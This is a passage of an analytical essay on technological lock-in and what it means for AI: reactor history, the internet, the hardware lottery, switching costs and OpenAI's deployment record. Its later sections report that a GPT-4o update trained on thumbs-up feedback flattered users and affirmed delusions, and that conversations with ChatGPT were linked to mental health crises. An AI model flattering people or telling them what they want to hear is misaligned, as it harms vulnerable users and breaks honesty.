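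Manufacturers then added subsidies of their own. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a plant at Oyster Creek in New Jersey for a fixed price. General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants on such terms and lost a great deal of money on them. But their engineers gained experience from the orders, which also led other electricity companies to see light water as the safe choice. In 1969 France switched from its own gas-cooled design to light water for new plants.

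This fits Arthur's model well. The Navy gave light water a head start, builders learned from each plant, and the technology became more attractive as more people bought it. The Navy's choice was also weak evidence about the best way to make electricity, because a submarine reactor has to fit into a very small space and a power station's doesn't.

Whether light water was worse is less certain. Cowan treats it as inferior, and there are some good reasons to think so. Gas-cooled reactors can run hotter and turn more of their heat into electricity. Canada's heavy-water reactors can use natural uranium and refuel without shutting down. But heavy water is expensive, and gas-cooled reactors often disappointed. Britain began building one at Dungeness in 1965, and it produced no electricity until 1983.

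Defenders of the rival designs can reply that those designs had much less money and practice behind them. That is true, but it also means we can infer little about a neglected technology's potential, good or bad, from its poor record. For example, nobody knows how a gas-cooled reactor would perform today if the US Navy had spent the 1950s perfecting it.

In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the reactor case is probably second-degree path dependence. The Navy had sound reasons for its choice, and no one in 1955 could have been sure which reactor would produce the cheapest and safest electricity in 1985. It might be third-degree if the government could have kept several designs going for a few more years at a reasonable cost. The government did fund work on other reactors, but it was in a hurry.

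It is also an unusual example of a market getting stuck, because the state was the main customer, funder and promoter from the beginning. Public money gave the winning design its lead, which should worry anyone who wants governments to help choose AI's dominant design. But public money can also keep an alternative in use after most of the world has chosen something else, as Canada's government did by supporting its heavy-water reactors.

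### The internet and the Morris worm

Bommasani and colleagues blame the internet's security weaknesses, their main example of lock-in, on choices its designers made when it served a small, trusted group of users. Researchers were already worried about computer security in the 1970s. A 1976 article in *ACM Computing Surveys* recorded 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000.

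In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to count the machines on the internet, but the worm spread out of control and infected 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Bommasani and colleagues say that the courts dealt with him but the underlying weaknesses remained, and that by the time the internet became commercial, it was too late to secure its foundations.

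This is a case of harmful lock-in only if a secure design was feasible at the time. The worm is not a very good example, because it got in through faults in the software on individual computers and did not depend on the internet's basic design. One program failed to check the length of the messages it received, and a mail program had a testing feature that outsiders could use to run commands. The worm also guessed weak passwords and exploited computers set up to accept logins from one another. Programmers in 1988 knew how to avoid the first two faults and fixed them within days, so those faults were not locked in.

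The internet's protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data, are a better candidate. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the first version of the main ones in 1974, without built-in encryption or any reliable way to check who had sent a message. A secure design for the general public would have been very difficult then. Strangers who want to exchange encrypted messages need a safe way to agree on a key, and researchers first published a practical method in 1976. Computers were also slow and expensive. According to the 1976 article that Bommasani and colleagues quote, the "complexity and disorganization" of most operating systems also made security very hard to achieve. This supports their claim that experts saw the danger, but it also suggests that experts had no solution ready.

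Better security was probably possible by January 1983, when the network's operators switched to the new protocols, because the basic methods of encryption were public and only a few hundred computers had to change. But it would have been slow and awkward to use, and might have put off some of the people who made the internet valuable by joining it. Encryption alone would not have stopped the Morris worm either, because an infected computer can also send encrypted messages.

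Not all of the weaknesses lasted either. In the mid-1990s Netscape, which made an early web browser, added encryption on top of the existing protocols, and most web traffic now uses a later version of it. A website and a browser could start using encryption without waiting for anyone else. It is still fairly easy, though, to forge the sender of an email or to misdirect another network's traffic. The remedies work well only when a great many organisations adopt them, and the first adopters get little benefit.

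Bommasani and colleagues are right that weaknesses in the early internet were expensive, but their cost figures are inconsistent. They write that missing the opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", and then that consumers lose between 0.9 and 4.1 per cent of GDP a year, which for the United States would be hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither figure measures how much a better design in the 1970s would have saved, since criminals also exploit careless users and badly written programs. The original protocols look like second-degree path dependence, while the failure to improve them in the early 1980s may have been closer to third-degree.

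### When lock-in is likely to do harm

Harmful lock-in is possible, but critics of the idea have good reason to doubt its most famous example. Lock-in is most likely when the better technology looks worse at first and becomes better only through use. If it is better from the start, as in Hossain and Morgan's experiment, people have a good chance of finding it. Lock-in also requires the advantages of popularity to keep growing until they outweigh differences in what people want. Otherwise several technologies can share the market, as they do in Arthur's model when the gains from adoption run out.

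The outcome also depends on whether anyone can fund the better technology through its early years and expects to recover the money. A company with a patent and patient investors may do this, and so may a government, as Canada's did. An open standard that nobody owns has no such sponsor, and neither does an idea so undeveloped that nobody can tell whether it is worth the money. If a competitor is improving quickly, catching up becomes more expensive the longer a sponsor waits.

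Lock-in also depends on whether people can switch one at a time. Web encryption spread because each website could adopt it separately, and a good adapter can let users of other products switch separately too. Lock-in is much stronger when everyone has to switch together, or when switching means giving up an expensive machine or years of training. Typists had this kind of problem, but there was probably no much better keyboard for them to switch to.

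The last condition is that the people who make the early choices want something different from the people who live with the results. The Navy needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine, and the first users of the internet mostly trusted one another. Liebowitz and Margolis expect someone to get a better technology adopted because there is money in it, but there may be little money in a reactor that is better only because it is less likely to harm the people who live nearby. Those people don't buy the reactor, so its maker may have no way to charge them for the improvement, and a cheaper, more dangerous reactor can keep its lead even when everybody knows which is better.

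## How hard AI's architecture and products are to change now

A company that wants to replace the transformer needs chips that run the new design quickly, software to train it and engineers who understand it, but most of what it can buy or hire suits the transformer. Its customers don't need to learn anything new, unlike typists switching to a better keyboard.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that machine-learning researchers underrate how much their tools determine which ideas succeed. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

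Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the methods they needed by the end of the 1980s, but training a network with many layers takes an enormous number of matrix multiplications, which multiply and add up whole grids of numbers. Ordinary processors worked through instructions one at a time and repeatedly had to wait for data from memory. AI researchers also mostly used LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

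Graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers developed for video games and animation, do many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s researchers began using them to train neural networks. Hooker reports that a 2012 Google project used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats, and that a project a year later did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

The transformer took this further. A recurrent network, the previous standard for language, must finish processing each word before it starts the next. During training, a transformer can process every word at the same time. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this as the transformer's practical advantage, since it also matched recurrent networks on translation. In *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), Seol, an independent researcher, concludes that the transformer was merely the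 easiest option. He points out that the brain uses differently structured regions for different jobs, though this doesn't show that a computer has to.

It is hard to separate luck from merit in the transformer's success. An architecture that learns faster on the chips people already own is better for anyone paying for the training. The transformer might still be worse than a rival that nobody has built a chip for, but testing that would require building the chip.

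Hooker suggests that hardware may have held back the capsule network, which researchers designed to keep track of how the parts of an image fit together. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. She doesn't claim that it would have beaten other designs on different hardware, and admits that such questions are hard to answer. But a researcher who has to wait much longer for each result will probably work on something else.

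"The Hardware Lottery" is encouraging in one way, because it shows that neural networks succeeded after decades without suitable hardware. But that happened only after gamers had paid for the right chip. A government or company that wants to test a neglected architecture today would have to pay for the hardware itself or hope that another market happens to produce it.

### Whether research has narrowed

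If hardware and money have drawn everybody towards one kind of AI, research papers should have become more alike. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos searched 1.84 million papers for work on AI and sorted it by topic. They measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were, both separately and together, and found that diversity had stagnated even though the number of AI papers had grown rapidly. Research involving companies was narrower and more influential than academic research. Companies concentrated on deep learning that needed a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, ethics and uses such as health.

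Their data stop in August 2020, before ChatGPT, so they are now a historical baseline. Two later studies find more than stagnation. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), by Lu, Bao and colleagues, examines 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It measures how unequally attention was distributed among keywords, on a scale from 0, where every keyword gets the same amount, to 1, where one keyword gets it all. The figure stayed close to 0.26 until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and then rose to 0.33 over eight years. AI's share of the papers rose from 40 per cent to over 55 per cent, and more than half of researchers' moves between subfields ended in AI.

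Lu and colleagues also argue that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one will need. This is a much bigger claim, with weaker evidence. They count each noun that keeps appearing in abstracts as an idea, so a change in vocabulary could make it look as if an idea had disappeared. They also say that too few years have passed since 2022 to draw a definite conclusion about language models.

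The other study puts the start of the narrowing earlier. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers. Computer science papers became steadily more alike from 2015, when the data begin, though the trend has slowed slightly since 2021. So the narrowing began before companies sold chat assistants, and probably before the transformer.

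Bekkerman and colleagues also show that such a measure can easily mislead. Most of the apparent convergence among papers in medicine and biology came from stock phrases about licensing and authors' contributions, and the trend largely disappeared when the researchers removed 105 of these phrases. They attribute the convergence in computer science to its topics. But the share of computer science papers that follow a standard order of five sections also rose from 25 to 55 per cent, so formulaic writing may explain a little of the convergence there too.

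Language models have become a popular research subject. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts five papers on large language models at the main conference on natural language processing in 2022, and 447 in 2025. The transformer has also spread beyond language. *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis* (2025) examined 55,997 collections of published code and measured how much code different fields share. The overlap between transformers and computer vision, by this measure, grew from about 8 per cent in 2020 to 20 per cent in 2023.

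But none of these studies counts architectures. A paper on large language models may be about replacing the transformer, and two papers with different vocabularies may both use a transformer. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) blames shared tools and benchmarks for narrowing the search for other architectures, a complaint similar to Myers West and Kak's, but doesn't measure the effect.

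AI research has already moved away from one dominant architecture, which is the best evidence that it can do so. According to *Citations Are Late* (2026), recurrent models' share of language research papers fell from 43 per cent in 2016 to 7 per cent by 2022, while the transformer's share rose from zero to 47 per cent.

Replacing the transformer could be harder than replacing recurrent networks was. The transformer ran faster than recurrent networks on the GPUs that researchers already had, which helped it replace them. A rival that runs badly on GPUs would lack that advantage. Transformers also have an industry behind them that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which recurrent networks did not have.

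### Mixing the transformer with something cheaper

The transformer suits GPUs better in training than when generating text. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Patel and Singh explain that the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory for each token and uses them only once before the next step, so much of its arithmetic capacity sits idle.

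Long texts make this worse. Under full attention, the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also keeps a record of every earlier token, known as the key-value cache. Patel and Singh calculate that the weights of the smallest Llama 2 model take up 13.4 gigabytes, and that its cache for a text of 128,000 tokens would take up 68.7. (That is longer than the model can actually handle, but newer ones can.)

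Linear attention replaces the growing record with a summary of fixed size, which saves memory but may lose details needed later. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, also keep a fixed-size memory. A hybrid uses full attention in some layers and one of these methods in the rest. As *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains, the aim is to make the model cheaper to run while keeping its ability to find details in a long text. If only a quarter of the layers in that Llama model kept full attention, the cache would shrink from 68.7 gigabytes to about 17, plus a small amount for the summaries.

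Several companies have released hybrids. Alibaba used linear attention in three of every four layers of Qwen3-Next in September 2025, and kept a similar arrangement in Qwen3.5, its flagship of February 2026. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and IBM's Granite 4.0 combine Mamba layers with attention. Smaller hybrids appeared earlier, and *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites many of them, including Griffin, Zamba and Falcon-H1.

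MiniMax, a Chinese developer, built its models of early 2025 mostly from linear attention but returned to full attention with M2 that October. Its engineers said that their hybrids had looked as good as full attention on common benchmarks but did worse on complicated reasoning at a large scale, and that the supporting software for linear attention was less mature. The first reason concerns the design's merits, but the second is an example of the hardware lottery, since the software is less mature partly because fewer people use it.

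OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the internal design of their leading models. Some of these models may already be hybrids, in which case part of the architecture has changed without customers noticing.

Changing to a hybrid may not require a new base model. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* cites several methods for converting a trained transformer into a hybrid, such as training the hybrid to imitate it. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* treats the conversion largely as a choice of which layers keep full attention. If such methods work well on the largest models, a company could try a cheaper design without repeating most of the pre-training.

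A hybrid is still closely related to the transformer, so it wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants a different kind of AI altogether. But it shows that developers can replace even attention, the transformer's most distinctive part, piece by piece when doing so saves money. DeepSeek shrank the cache by roughly a factor of ten for the same reason. There may be no similar incentive to adopt a design that is safer but more expensive.

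### Diffusion and world models

Two other lines of research depart further from today's language models. One develops diffusion language models, which start with a passage that is entirely blanked out or scrambled and improve many words at once over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. This can be very fast. Google said in May 2025 that its experimental Gemini Diffusion wrote about 1,500 tokens a second. The start-up Inception, which sells a diffusion model called Mercury, raised $50 million in November 2025, much less than a leading company spends on a single system.

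A world model learns to predict how a situation will change, often from video. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates scenes that a user can move through for a few minutes, and Meta has used another world model, V-JEPA 2, to plan a robot arm's movements. Investors have become more willing to fund this approach. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

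LeCun argues that models that write one token at a time accumulate errors, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* repeats the argument. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it will get through 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time and will almost never get through 1,000. But this assumes that the model can't notice a mistake and go back, and today's coding agents routinely run their code, find errors and fix them. The argument is a reason to fund alternatives, but it doesn't show that the current approach will fail.

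These rivals have attracted significant investment, so they are not completely shut out, but the industry spends far more on its present course. Patel and Singh report that the five largest technology companies put over $400 billion into data centres in 2025, about 400 times what AMI Labs raised.

Most diffusion language models also contain a transformer, and so does V-JEPA 2, but researchers train these networks to do different tasks. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it, also differs from an agent mainly in its task and training. So AI could change a great deal while the transformer remained dominant, and replacing the transformer wouldn't necessarily make AI safer.

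### What would survive in the data centre

Much of the $400 billion pays for things that don't depend on the transformer. Buildings, power connections and cooling systems can support almost any kind of computing. GPUs are more specialised, but they can run any program that consists mainly of matrix multiplications, including hybrids, diffusion models and the main world models. According to Patel and Singh, GPUs still account for roughly 80 per cent of revenue from AI chips.

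The investments most at risk are chips designed only for transformers. Patel and Singh mention two start-ups, Etched and d-Matrix, that make chips specifically for transformer workloads. Such a chip can be more efficient because it leaves out whatever a transformer doesn't need, but for the same reason it may be useless for anything else. In *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), Yazdanbakhsh of Google DeepMind warns that hardware built for the transformers of 2020 may soon be out of date if newer models change how attention works. He also worries that specialised chips could narrow the range of workable methods too early.

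Buyers have a good reason to avoid specialised chips if models keep changing, which helps keep the choice of architecture open. If buyers become confident that the transformer will last, they will buy the cheaper specialised chips, and the transformer will then be harder to replace. The continuing dominance of GPUs suggests that most buyers aren't yet confident enough to switch.

Chips also need replacing much sooner than buildings, so a data centre's owner can regularly install something different, provided someone has designed it. Hooker reports that a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, and that making it was only worthwhile if people would use it for more than three years. Even if a leading chip now costs ten times as much to design, the five companies can afford it, because that is about 0.2 per cent of what they spent in 2025. But they lack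 a reason to believe that enough people will want to run an architecture that hardly anyone has tried.

A data centre can lose most of its value while still working perfectly well. Suppose a new architecture did the same work with a tenth of the computing power. Owners might then have far more data centres than they needed, unless cheaper AI led people to use ten times as much. A company that owns many data centres therefore has less to gain from such a discovery than a start-up that owns none. Memory is an exception because it is already scarce. Patel and Singh cite a forecast that the shortage of fast memory for AI chips will last until at least the end of 2027, so everyone has a reason to want models that need less of it.

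### Moving from one model to another

Customers can change models more easily than the industry can change architectures. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, an essay of July 2026, argue that leading models are much alike and that switching between them costs little. (Akash Kapur is a visiting fellow at Princeton, and no relation of Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor.)

That is good for customers and bad for sellers. If two companies sell the same thing, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, and they may keep undercutting each other until the price barely covers the cost of producing another answer. Neither would then recover what it spent on data centres and training. Narayanan and Kapur put expected investment in AI infrastructure at $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s.

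A study of six earlier industries that needed huge investments, including railways, electricity and aviation, found that the companies that built the infrastructure rarely kept much of the value it created. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid so much fibre-optic cable that prices collapsed, and shareholders lost roughly $2 trillion. Cloud computing was one of two partial exceptions. Cloud providers kept their profits partly by making it expensive for customers to leave, for example by charging them to move their data out.

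Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to do something similar by moving "up the stack", from selling access to a model to selling the software and services that a firm builds its work around. A bank can replace a model that summarises its letters fairly quickly, but would find it much harder to replace a system that the supplier's engineers have connected to the bank's records, approval rules and staff training.

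Activant Capital's *Forward Deployed Lock-In* (2026), an investor's analysis, describes two ventures from May 2026 meant to help companies put AI to work. Anthropic announced a $1.5 billion business with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and another investment firm. A week later, OpenAI launched its own with $4 billion and bought a consultancy of 150 people for it.

So far, this evidence shows that the companies want to create switching costs, but not that they have succeeded. Customers who have been locked into software contracts before may insist on being able to leave, and free open-weight models give them leverage. But the companies have a strong incentive to create switching costs, because without them they may never earn back their investment. Low switching costs in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that they will still be low in 2030.

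### One-dollar AI for the US government

The US government's OneGov programme shows how such dependence might begin. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, arranged for the whole executive branch to get ChatGPT or Claude for $1 per agency and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. The procurement lawyer Michael Garland wrote for Federal News Network in June 2026 that, by May, more than 120 agency orders had given access to 3.4 million government users. That is slightly more than the estimated size of the federal workforce.

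Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the US Air Force, protested the deals to the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints about federal contracts. He argued that they were "100% designed to get people locked in". The cheap offers covered the chat window but generally not the API, which an agency would need to build its own software and send each request to whichever company's model it preferred. Chaillan had a commercial interest, since he had founded Ask Sage, which sells access to several models through one service. The office dismissed the protests in December for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether he was right.

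Garland thinks he was. He compares the $1 deals with the Department of Veterans Affairs' contract for Microsoft software. The department has come to depend on that software over decades and now pays $930 million a year for it. An established supplier can charge that much, but the contract covers a large collection of mature software, so it is weak evidence of what a chat assistant will cost.

Garland's account of what an agency would lose by leaving a supplier is more useful. The agency could take its documents and old conversations with it, but it would lose any model it had fine-tuned on the supplier's platform, the agents it had set up there, and the index that lets the AI search its files. The General Services Administration has proposed a contract clause to give agencies ownership of their data, and Garland replies that owning data doesn't guarantee being able to use it. He may overstate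 the problem a little. An agency that keeps its documents and training examples can use them to rebuild the index and fine-tune another model, so the cost of switching is the cost of redoing that work. It could also fine-tune an open-weight model and keep the result.

The number of users doesn't show whether agencies are locked in, because it includes people who have access but may have tried the assistant only once or twice. An agency could also have bought all three products for $2.47 and let its staff compare them, which ought to make it easier to leave any one of them. Lock-in will be easier to judge when prices go up. If agencies then drop the products they don't need or make the suppliers compete for their business, the cheap offers will have been a good deal for them.

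The companies' pricing has a more immediate effect on the kind of AI that agencies use. The companies offered chat assistants for a dollar but left the API out of the offer. An agency that wanted to build a task-specific tool of the kind Ghosh and colleagues recommend would have had to pay the usual price, even though it could get a perfectly good chat assistant for almost nothing.

### Memory and shared protocols

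For individuals, the most obvious new barrier to switching assistants is memory. Since 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations, so someone who has used it for a year may not have to explain their job, allergies or taste in prose again, as they would to a new assistant. Garland also expects users to become attached to an assistant that flatters them, and some people objected strongly when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model.

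How much this matters depends on the form of the memory. If the memory is a set of written notes, a user can copy them into a rival product in a few minutes, and Anthropic already offers a way to import them. If the assistant instead searches thousands of old conversations, the user needs a full export and a rival product that can use it. A law requiring companies to provide such an export would cost them fairly little now, while there are few formats to reconcile.

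Agents raise the same problem with tools. An agent is only useful if it can reach a calendar, a database or a company's accounts, and somebody has to build each connection. Connecting five agents to 200 tools separately would take 1,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each agent and each tool needs only one, or 205 in all.

Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and that December Anthropic handed it to a foundation that several companies support. Google's Agent2Agent protocol similarly connects agents to one another. A firm that has connected its accounts to one agent through a shared protocol can connect them to a competitor's agent without starting again.

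Garland writes that real interoperability between AI platforms doesn't exist. He is right about fine-tuned models and custom agents, because the protocols cover only the connections. His example of success is email, whose main protocol became an open standard in 1982, before any company was big enough to prevent it. Agent makers agreed on a way to connect tools at a similarly early stage, even though each might have liked to own it.

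But a shared protocol can make it harder for the industry to move away from agents that call tools, even if it makes switching suppliers easier. Once thousands of software companies have built connections for these agents, a product that works differently will have to do without those connections or imitate an agent. The protocol gives agents increasing returns to adoption, as in Arthur's model, and the whole industry shares those returns. Security weaknesses in a protocol could last in the same way, as some of email's have.

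### Subscriptions, usage fees and advertising

AI companies make money from general-purpose models mainly through subscriptions, usage fees and advertising, and the leading companies rely on these to different degrees. OpenAI earned most of its 2025 income from ChatGPT subscriptions, whereas Anthropic earned most of its income from businesses, largely through usage fees. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements for Americans who use ChatGPT free or on its cheapest plan. Google can fund Gemini with advertising income from its other products.

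A subscription rewards a company for keeping people signed up. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month and each answer costs the company one cent. The company loses money if the customer gets more than 2,000 answers in a month, so its ideal customer values the product highly but doesn't use it much. The company therefore has reason to keep answers short, use a cheaper model when it can do so without losing customers, and make leaving inconvenient.

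Usage fees reverse this. The company earns more when a model writes at length or an agent takes many steps, so it has less reason to help customers reuse an old answer, as Morozov found with his language app. Competition limits this effect, because a business that gets a large bill can switch to another provider. Usage fees also let a firm pay for a model without adopting any company's chat window, which leaves more room for other kinds of product.

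A company that sells advertisements earns more when people stay longer and reveal more about what they want, and it may be tempted to favour an advertiser in an answer that looks impartial. But advertisements also fund access for people who couldn't afford a subscription.

None of these is fixed yet, and OpenAI added advertising more than three years after it launched ChatGPT. But the amount the companies have committed to spend limits the choice. Garland cites an estimate by the consultants Bain that the industry will need $2 trillion in revenue a year by 2030 to pay for the computing power it is building. If all of today's nearly one billion users paid $20 a month, that would bring in about $240 billion a year, or 12 per cent of what is needed. The companies would have to find the rest by selling to businesses, advertising or charging a great deal more, unless they decide to build less.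 A public service, or a tool that people use briefly and then close, would be easy enough to design but would bring in too little to pay for what these companies have already promised to build.

### How fixed each layer is

How hard AI is to change varies so much between layers that a single answer would be misleading. These judgements are for late 2026, and the ones about suppliers and business models could soon be out of date.

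| Layer | What holds it in place | What makes it easier to change | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Chips, software and skills that suit the transformer; narrower research | Hybrids already on sale; customers rarely notice a change | Easy to modify, hard to replace with anything that runs badly on GPUs |
| Data centres | Very large sums already spent; chips made only for transformers | Buildings, power and GPUs suit many designs | Mostly reusable, but owners could lose money if AI needed less computing |
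| Choice of supplier | Fine-tuned models, custom agents, stored memory, embedded engineers | Similar models, open weights, shared protocols | Weak lock-in now, likely to grow among firms and agencies |
| Chat assistants and agents as products | Habits, cheap offers, tools built for agents | Other products can use the same models | Moderate and probably rising |
| Business model | Investors and data centres that need very high revenue | Companies can combine or add ways of charging | Flexible in form, but hard to change to anything that earns much less |

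## What deployment has corrected and what it has entrenched

Developers can change how an assistant behaves within days, even if they can't easily change the industry around it. So iterative deployment has a fair chance of fixing a fault if somebody notices it and the company wants to remove it. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which wrote many of the accounts itself and chose what to include.

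### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, it worried most about political disinformation. It gave access to a small group first, and capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propaganda campaigns had involved people writing long texts.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had monitored use of its model and stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing it. Some had misused it in ways OpenAI hadn't expected, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. A trial with longer texts showed that the cap on text length had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short, misleading posts were the bigger danger.

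OpenAI rewrote its policies and built new tests, because academic tests didn't match the misuse it was seeing. It also built programs to recognise hateful, violent or erotic text, and used them to clean the training data for later models. Deployment therefore corrected OpenAI's forecast of misuse. It is harder to say whether misuse fell, since OpenAI published no figures from before and after, and its count of "hundreds" of misusers includes only those it caught.

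One of the repairs was also popular with customers. OpenAI had fine-tuned its InstructGPT models to follow users' intentions, as part of its research on long-term safety, and programmers overwhelmingly preferred them to the original GPT-3. But OpenAI warned that a customer's interests can differ from society's. For instance, fully automated copywriting might help the people who sell the text while making the internet worse for readers.

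Another lesson from those years, that people can form harmful attachments to chatbots, didn't last. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how the app Replika used OpenAI's technology to give people artificial friends. Many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing advice. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". By 2025 people were becoming dependent on OpenAI's own chatbot.

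### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It made many versions and compared the best few in an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of some of its users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong, because it praised people extravagantly and pushed too hard to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April.

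OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how changes in training made ChatGPT more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. OpenAI's pre-release checks also didn't include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

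Users noticed the flattery almost immediately. When one jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That was a quick repair for a product that 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

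Complaints led OpenAI to remove the absurd flattery, but a milder kind remained the default. The company went back to a version from March, which Sam Altman had also described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The people harmed most by this often saw nothing to complain about. In March, Altman and other executives had begun receiving emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it; nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many of the people would have fallen ill anyway. OpenAI couldn't have known either, because it was searching conversations for fraud and foreign propaganda but not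 yet for signs of distress.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. The finding is still awkward for OpenAI, which treats frequent return visits as a sign of success.

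OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block the release of any model that behaved badly, even if users liked it. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, flattered people less and challenged delusions more. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University judged it better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people among 800 million weekly users.

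This was a much better repair, but it soon came under commercial pressure. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition was fiercer than ever. One of his goals was to increase daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. That month Altman announced that the company had dealt with the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. OpenAI also planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, although OpenAI had stopped Replika from offering them.

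### The protest over GPT-4o

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed an attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. One person who ran a creative business called the model a partner and its sudden removal a huge blow. Lai found that people objected to losing the choice, whatever they thought of GPT-5. The posts were all public, in English and from only 381 accounts, so they can't show what most users felt.

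*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection of about 57,400 posts by theme. Roughly 15 per cent described people's experiences with GPT-4o, a similar share discussed OpenAI's response and whether to trust the company, and about 10 per cent concerned users' rights and how companies govern AI, so grief was only part of the protest. A business that has spent months learning how to get good work out of a model also has an ordinary switching cost.

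The attachment is more troubling, because the product helped to create it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that people may fight the withdrawal of a model tuned to respond to their emotions. If that model is also harmful, the people it affects most may defend it.

Even so, GPT-4o wasn't locked in for long. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and on 13 February it removed the model from ChatGPT, though programmers could still use it through the API. The low figure partly reflects OpenAI's decision to restore the model only for paying subscribers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes some users who were so unwilling to lose it that they built their own versions.

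The protest delayed GPT-4o's removal by about six months and had a more lasting effect on its successors. OpenAI says the feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. This control is a reasonable response to the protest, but it also lets users who want flattery ask for something closer to it.

### How use trains the next model

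Because OpenAI had deliberately added the thumbs-up reward to training, it could trace the problem and correct it. But people's use of a model can also shape later models without anyone intending it. People publish the answers they like, developers collect text from the web, and the next model learns from that text. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) points out that this happened with GPT-3.5, whose training data included text that people had produced with GPT-3 and chosen to share.

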